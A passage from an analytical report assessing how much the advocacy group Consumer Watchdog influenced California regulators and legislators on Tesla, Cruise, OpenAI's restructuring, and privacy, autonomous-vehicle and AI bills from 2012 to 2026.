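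Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on February 17 that Tesla would keep its licences. Tesla had already renamed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On February 13, it had sued to overturn the false advertising ruling, arguing that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused. That argument looks weak because Tesla's own poll had found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

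### Did the complaint lead to the case?

The DMV probably did not need Consumer Watchdog to tell it about the problem. It had written the advertising rule with "auto-pilot" in mind. By Tesla's account, the department had also looked into the Autopilot name in 2014, and into that and other phrases in 2017, but took no action either time. It seems to have lacked the will to act more than information. The crashes, videos and wider release of Tesla's software between 2018 and 2021 are more likely than Consumer Watchdog to have changed its mind.

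The 2018 complaint could still have had some effect. It gave the DMV a workable legal theory, and the 2019 letter made it harder for Gordon, the new director, to say that nobody had raised the matter. Gordon was still the director when the DMV opened its review. But nobody at the DMV has said that either document influenced the review, and the three-year gap makes a direct link hard to infer.

The delay also gave Tesla a defense. In 2023 the company argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*. The argument failed, but it would have been harder to make if the DMV had acted when the groups first complained.

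The Tesla ruling matches Consumer Watchdog's complaint unusually closely. The group identified the right company, product names and legal problem years before the DMV brought charges. The Center for Auto Safety did too, and Consumer Reports also criticized the Autopilot name.

### Cruise

Consumer Watchdog's warning about Cruise came much closer in time to regulators' decisions. Kloczko wrote to the CPUC on August 4, 2023, shortly before the commission let Cruise expand its paid service. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and a crash that happened after the letter explains the suspension far better than the letter does.

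On October 2 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at around 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video the company showed them ended when the car first stopped. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the full video at the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to rely on the full video to inform officials, but internet trouble may have kept officials from seeing all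 of it, and the employees did not mention the dragging aloud.

The DMV's main grounds for the suspension were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second ground probably made the suspension more severe than the crash alone would have. The DMV relies on manufacturers' own certifications, so it cannot easily let a company keep its permit when it doesn't trust that company's reports.

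Other authorities penalised Cruise for its handling of the crash reports. The company agreed to pay $112,500 to settle the CPUC's case and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. The loss of the California permits had put Cruise further behind Waymo, so the suspension probably contributed to GM's decision, though GM did not say so.

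The DMV's order does not cite Consumer Watchdog or any other advocacy group. Kloczko's warning for the group was mostly about robotaxis that stopped in traffic and got in the way of emergency crews, whereas the car in October did its worst damage by moving when it should have stayed still. He was right that Cruise was not ready to expand, but the DMV had been investigating the company since August, when it got Cruise to halve its fleet.

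Consumer Watchdog can fairly say that it warned about Cruise, but it has little basis for saying that it caused the suspension.

### OpenAI

Other organisations led the fight over OpenAI's restructuring, and Consumer Watchdog does not appear to have played a distinct part in it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have received shares but given up control.

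Public Citizen, a consumer group based in Washington, had been pressing California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, about OpenAI's nonprofit status since January 2024. The San Francisco Foundation, a grantmaking charity, and LatinoProsperity, an economic-justice group, led a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI, which petitioned Bonta in April 2025 with the support of more than 50 organisations. Both campaigns argued that OpenAI's assets belonged to the public and that the attorney general had to protect them. The coalition wanted the charity's full share of the company's value to go to nonprofits independent of OpenAI.

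In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, directly acknowledged outside pressure, saying that the decision followed talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and with "civic leaders", whom he did not name. Among the advocacy groups, Public Citizen and EyesOnOpenAI have the strongest claim to have contributed to that pressure, but the two attorneys general had much more leverage because they had the legal power to block the plan.

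Bonta and his Delaware counterpart announced the final terms on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider the charitable mission, not shareholders' interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. OpenAI also promised Bonta that it would stay in California and notify his office of major changes in its governance.

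These terms met the critics' demand that the nonprofit keep control, at least formally, but not their demand for independence. Almost everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, so they would be supervising themselves. The critics had wanted a separate charity to hold the assets, partly because a foundation that depends on OpenAI's share price has a reason to favour the company's growth. The safety committee's power is a gain on paper, but its value depends on whether its members will use it against a company in which their foundation owns a quarter of the shares.

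In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged their rival ballot proposals on children's use of AI chatbots into a single measure. Some child-safety advocates objected that a company should not write the rules for its own products. It is not clear whether Consumer Watchdog, which has long experience with ballot campaigns, joined them.

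## Bills, industry lobbying and outside judgments of the group

Consumer Watchdog has a poor record on bills. It opposed the law that opened California's roads to driverless cars. It backed five technology bills that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In 2025 it co-sponsored a pricing bill that never reached the governor. Several ideas from the failed bills later reappeared in narrower laws or regulations, usually with other organisations in the lead.

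### SB 1298 and the privacy clause

In 2012, Jamie Court asked the Assembly speaker to add privacy protections to Senator Alex Padilla's SB 1298, which had already passed the Senate 37–0, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-drive autos raise privacy concerns*. The bill did not limit what carmakers could do with the data their cars collected.

Committee staff proposed the privacy clause that became law. In *SB 1298 (Padilla)* (2012), the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis for the June 25 hearing, Howard Posner wrote that "privacy advocates" wanted cars to collect only the data needed to operate them, and to keep it no longer than necessary, unless the owner opted in. Posner doubted that anyone could say which data a car needed. He suggested that manufacturers instead tell buyers what the car would collect, so that buyers could decide whether they still wanted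 it. The committee added his suggestion to the bill.

Consumer Watchdog rejected the idea on the day of the hearing. John Simpson argued that listing the data was not enough, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Don't Allow Google's Driverless Cars On Our Highways Without Strong Privacy Protection*. In August he told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the amended bill was "completely insufficient" because users still had no control over their data. He asked for the limits Posner had described, in almost the same words, and for a ban on using the data for marketing without consent. Consumer Watchdog also argued that Google could not be trusted with the data because its Street View cars had collected emails and passwords from private Wi-Fi networks.

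Consumer Watchdog did not get the limits on data collection it wanted. The California Legislature's *SB 1298 (Padilla)* (2012), an analysis of the final Assembly version, lists data collection as one of two unresolved disputes. The other was the carmakers' request for explicit protection from lawsuits over self-driving equipment that another company had added to their cars. The carmakers did not get that protection either. Simpson then asked Governor Jerry Brown to veto the bill, but Brown signed it.

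Posner had a point, because a company could claim that almost any sensor data helps its cars drive. But disclosure to buyers does little for robotaxi passengers, who don't buy the car. Staff proposed the clause in answer to the objection the group was making, so it is a credited change, though an odd one because the group thought it worthless. The official analyses never name Consumer Watchdog, but they list an opponent called "Consumer Alert", which may be a clerical error.

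### Driverless trucks and missing crash data

The Teamsters union led the campaign for two autonomous vehicle bills that Newsom vetoed in 2024. AB 2286 would have required a human operator in autonomous trucks, and AB 3061 would have made companies report more about their cars' failures. The Teamsters (2024) promoted them as a package with SB 915, which would have required local approval for robotaxi services. Simpson had asked the DMV for a similar requirement in 2017. The Assembly Transportation Committee held SB 915 back, so it never reached Newsom.

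Newsom had already vetoed a nearly identical truck bill in 2023. The Teamsters had also backed that bill, and technology companies and chambers of commerce had opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Newsom gave more detailed reasons in his *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), writing that 35 jurisdictions already allowed tests of heavy autonomous vehicles and that the DMV was drafting rules to phase them in. He added that his office had offered several rounds of amendments without success.

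Justin Kloczko replied for Consumer Watchdog that the DMV's rules were weaker than the bill because they didn't require a safety driver in trucks with deployment permits. He called these the "current" rules, which was misleading because the rules then in force banned heavy autonomous trucks altogether. His criticism did apply to the draft rules, and the DMV's 2026 rules let such trucks run with nobody on board. Newsom had openly disagreed with the group about whether to allow this. The bill's author, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, returned in 2025 with AB 33, a narrower ban on driverless deliveries to homes and businesses. It was stalled on the Senate floor in July 2026.

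Consumer Watchdog had a clearer part in AB 3061. The DMV collected crash and disengagement reports while a company was testing its cars, but not after it moved to a deployment permit, so companies had to file fewer reports with the DMV on robotaxis carrying the public than on test cars. Staff analyst Emilio Perez quoted the group's letter on this point in the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *AB 3061 (Haney)* (2024) and concluded that the bill might help close a "data gap". Ten other organisations had registered support, including the Teamsters, the state firefighters' union and San Francisco's transportation authority.

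The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association was the only registered opponent at that stage. Perez noted that opponents would call the requirements "unworkable and duplicative", and some requirements did overlap with data that companies already gave the CPUC. He also highlighted the size of the fines, which could reach $131.6 million for a related series of violations.

Newsom's stated objection was mainly to the timetable. In his veto message, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), he wrote that the DMV could not be ready by July 31, 2025, and that its draft rules would address many of the same concerns. The DMV finished those rules nine months after that date. They gave the group part of the data it wanted, but later than the bill would have. Companies must report when commercial robotaxis get stuck in traffic, but the rules end the disengagement reports that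 AB 3061 would have extended.

On the day he vetoed these two bills, Newsom signed AB 1777, by Assemblymember Phil Ting. An early version would have made companies liable for their cars' traffic violations. The final law instead lets police issue notices of noncompliance. It also requires an emergency telephone line, which the DMV later wrote into its rules, and a way for first responders near a car to speak to a remote operator. Kloczko's post on the session's technology bills does not mention AB 1777.

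Legislators took up stalled robotaxis again in 2026 with SB 1246, which passed the Senate 27–9. According to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the July version required companies to send technicians to stalled cars. It also let city attorneys sue when a car blocked an emergency for more than 30 minutes. San Francisco officials and Kloczko had complained to the CPUC about such blockages before its 2023 vote.

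### Privacy and AI safety bills

AB 3048 would have required browsers and mobile operating systems to offer a setting that tells every site a person visits not to sell their data. California law already requires businesses to honour that request, but without the setting, residents may have to contact hundreds of businesses separately. The state's privacy agency sponsored the bill. Consumer Reports, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than a dozen others had registered support by July 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 3048 (Lowenthal)* (2024). Consumer Watchdog was not among them, though it protested after the governor vetoed the bill.

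In *AB 3048 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the requirement for phones. He wrote that no major mobile operating system had such a setting and that developers should address design questions before regulators did. He also wrote that most browsers either had the setting or could add it with a plug-in. Kloczko answered that Chrome, Safari and Edge lacked it and had nearly 90% of the market. The privacy agency had given legislators a similar figure for desktop computers, so Newsom's point about browsers was weak. His objection about phones was more reasonable, although the bill's author had already agreed to delay that requirement until the agency wrote detailed rules. In October 2025 Newsom signed AB 566, which requires the setting in browsers from 2027 but not in mobile operating systems.

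AB 1949 would have required businesses to get consent before selling or sharing children's data, from parents for children under 13 and from teenagers themselves. Kloczko conceded that legislators had already "gutted" the bill by protecting businesses that did not know a user was a child. Newsom wrote that the bill would make businesses distinguish children from adults when collecting data, with unpredictable effects. In September 2026 he signed AB 226, which replaces the state's earlier design code for children's online services with stricter rules, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

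The best-known of the five, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions. Newsom objected that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public false confidence. Kloczko blamed lobbying by Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and technology investors. He was wrong to treat Anthropic as simply an opponent. The company had asked for amendments and, after winning some of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

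Kloczko also mocked the expert group that Newsom had convened instead. Its report helped shape SB 53, a bill by Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047. Newsom signed it in September 2025. SB 53 focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Consumer Watchdog had wanted a law on frontier AI, and California now has one, but the other groups that sponsored SB 1047 have a much better claim to have kept the idea alive.

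### Did industry cause the vetoes?

Kloczko said Newsom vetoed all five bills because he sided with big technology companies. He noted that TechNet, whose members include Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon, had opposed all five, and that the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed all but AB 3061.

The evidence is strongest for AB 3048. The Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition by July 2. On September 6 a coalition led by the Chamber sent Newsom a letter asking for a veto, arguing that browsers and mobile operating systems already competed to offer good privacy controls (California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 3048 (Lowenthal) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024)). Newsom vetoed the bill two weeks later on the similar ground that developers should act first. Consumer Reports also blamed industry, which it said had "worked overtime to squash this bill" (*California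 governor vetoes landmark bill for privacy rights*). A governor wary of technical mandates could have reached the same view without the letter, but the timing and the argument fit Kloczko's account.

The pattern of opposition is weaker evidence for the other vetoes, because TechNet and the Chamber oppose many bills and Newsom signs some of them. In September 2026, despite opposition led by the Chamber, he signed SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The state labour federation sponsored the bill, which restores some of the worker protections that the privacy agency had narrowed in its own rules.

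The table lists the main bills on which Consumer Watchdog took a public position.

| Bill | Position and role | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1298 (2012), driverless cars | Opponent; asked for a veto | Signed | Buyers must be told what data a car collects |
| AB 2286 (2024), operators in heavy trucks | Public supporter | Vetoed | 2026 DMV rules allow trucks with nobody on board |
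| AB 3061 (2024), incident reports | Registered supporter | Vetoed | 2026 DMV rules require some of the data |
| AB 3048 (2024), privacy settings | Public supporter | Vetoed | AB 566 (2025) covers browsers only |
| AB 1949 (2024), children's data | Public supporter | Vetoed | AB 226 (2026) sets different rules |
| SB 1047 (2024), frontier AI safety | Public supporter | Vetoed | SB 53 (2025) requires disclosure |
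| AB 446 (2025), surveillance pricing | Co-sponsor | Withdrawn by its author | AB 2564 introduced in 2026 |

### The pricing bill it co-sponsored

AB 446 is the best test of Consumer Watchdog's strength in the legislature, because the group co-sponsored the bill. Assemblymember Chris Ward introduced it to ban "surveillance pricing", in which a company uses personal data such as a shopper's browsing history or location to set the price that shopper pays. The other sponsors were Consumer Reports and the western branch of the United Food and Commercial Workers, a union that represents grocery workers.

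Much of the Assembly committee debate on the bill was about whether individuals should be able to sue companies that broke the law. One witness asked legislators to remove that right, and Ash Kalra, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, defended it as the best deterrent, according to Privacy Daily's *California Assembly Committee Advances Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2025). Several advertising groups opposed the bill. The sponsors got it through the Assembly 44–16 in May 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 10–2 in July.

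The Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost to the state and often cuts them down, sharply narrowed the bill on August 29, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Surveillance Pricing Measure Held Back by Sponsor* (2025). Ward shelved it less than a week later. In *Assemblymember Ward's "Surveillance Pricing" Bill (AB 446)* (2025), he blamed the committee's amendments and "misinformation from the opposition", and said he would not accept "watered-down half measures".

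Consumer Watchdog's *Industry Disinformation Kills Surveillance Pricing Bill* gave much the same account, calling the bill "gutted". Ward's agreement with the group is better evidence of industry's influence than Kloczko had for most of the 2024 vetoes, because Ward had negotiated over the bill himself. But Ward had reason to blame his opponents, and he chose to withdraw the bill when he could have accepted a weaker one. The sponsors had enough support to pass a strong bill in one house but not to protect it in the other. Ward tried again in February 2026 with AB 2564, according to the Office of Assemblymember Chris Ward's *Assemblymember Ward Reintroduces Legislation to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (2026).

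### Money and access

Technology companies and their executives can spend far more on politics than Consumer Watchdog can. The group spent $5.74 million on all its work in 2024, including insurance cases. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to a political committee that opposed state AI laws. That money was for national politics, not lobbying in Sacramento, so the two figures show only a difference in scale.

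Lobbying reports filed with the state would allow a closer comparison, but they do not break spending down by bill, so Google's total combines privacy and AI with every other issue on which it lobbies. Google and Meta also pay for lobbying through TechNet, so their own reports understate what they spend on lobbying. A consumer group may do much of its work through published reports and press releases, which do not count as lobbying.

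Even exact spending figures for each bill would not measure influence. A company may spend the most on bills it is losing, and may need to spend very little when it has an ally on the right committee. Supporters with excellent access can also lose, as the privacy agency did when Newsom vetoed the agency's bill.

The 2026 chatbot law, SB 1119, shows influence that spending totals would miss. Forlini reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in negotiating the text. Anthropic secured an exemption from the law's requirements by pointing out that it doesn't allow users under 18. The exemption may be sensible, and Anthropic probably won it more through argument than money. OpenAI endorsed the final bill, though it had opposed state AI laws a year earlier.

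TechNet told legislators that the legislature had removed an audit requirement from a 2025 chatbot law after "industry engagement", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). TechNet objected when SB 1119 brought audits back, but Newsom signed the bill in September with independent audits in it.

Consumer Watchdog does not appear among the registered supporters or opponents of SB 1119, one of the most important AI bills of 2026, in the committee lists from April or July. Supporters in July included Common Sense Media, Encode and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The bill built on a joint ballot measure on chatbots that Common Sense Media and OpenAI had halted by then. Other groups did the advocacy on this bill that Consumer Watchdog had done on surveillance pricing.

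### What outsiders have said

Published judgments of Consumer Watchdog's influence on technology policy seem to be rare. The sharpest remarks about the group, from Ricardo Lara's office and John Garamendi, concerned its insurance work.

Reporters usually quote the group as a critic and do not assess its effect. The Los Angeles Times article about Court's 2012 letter is typical. Such coverage shows that editors think the group's complaints are newsworthy, but it does not show that any official acted differently because of them.

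Legislators and their staff have occasionally used the group's work. Perez chose its letter to explain the gap in the DMV's data, although ten other supporters had registered. Senators Markey and Blumenthal used its complaints about Tesla in a similar way. In both cases officials relied on the group to describe a problem, which is a modest form of influence. Neither Perez nor the senators said the group had changed a decision. Ward's statement on withdrawing AB 446 doesn't mention the group, even though it was one of the bill's sponsors.
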